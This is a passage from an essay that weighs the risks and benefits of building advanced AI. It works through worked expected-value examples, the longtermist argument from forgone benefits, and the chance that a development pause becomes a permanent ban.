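Only Growiec and Prettner make a technology more dangerous because it is more beneficial. In the other papers, a bigger benefit therefore always strengthens the case for building the technology. If the risk grows too, expected value can rise or fall, depending on how much value each increase in power adds. Suppose a more powerful version of a technology raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent. If it also raises V₁ from 2 to 4, expected value rises from 1.8 to 3.2. If V₁ rises only from 2 to 2.2, because the future is already close to a ceiling on value, expected value falls to 1.76.

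### The argument from forgone benefits

Some longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities, worry that humanity might never build advanced AI. They argue people probably need it to settle other star systems, end scarcity and protect themselves from natural disasters. Without it, humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. Such a future could have a billionth of the value humanity might have achieved, so never building AI would be almost as great a loss as extinction. By the break-even formula, nearly any risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were to give up AI forever.

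One weak point is the claim that people need advanced AI. Over a hundred thousand years, scientists might learn to deflect asteroids or travel to other stars without it. But the strongest reply works even if the claim is true. As Bostrom argued in 2003, a delay loses very little value compared with extinction. Extinction would permanently rule out building superintelligence, but a society that declines to build it this century can still do so in the next.

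The argument is right that pauses carry a real danger of never ending. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a temporary moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. In the example with V₀ at 1 and V₁ at 10, a pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5.9 per cent. This risk is a reason to decide in advance what evidence would end a pause.

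But a ban would deprive humanity of its future only if every later generation kept it. Even if the chance of people lifting it were only 1 per cent each century, the chance that it lasted 100,000 years would be about one in 23,000. It would be much more likely to last if enforcing it required a world government so powerful that nobody could ever make it lift the ban.
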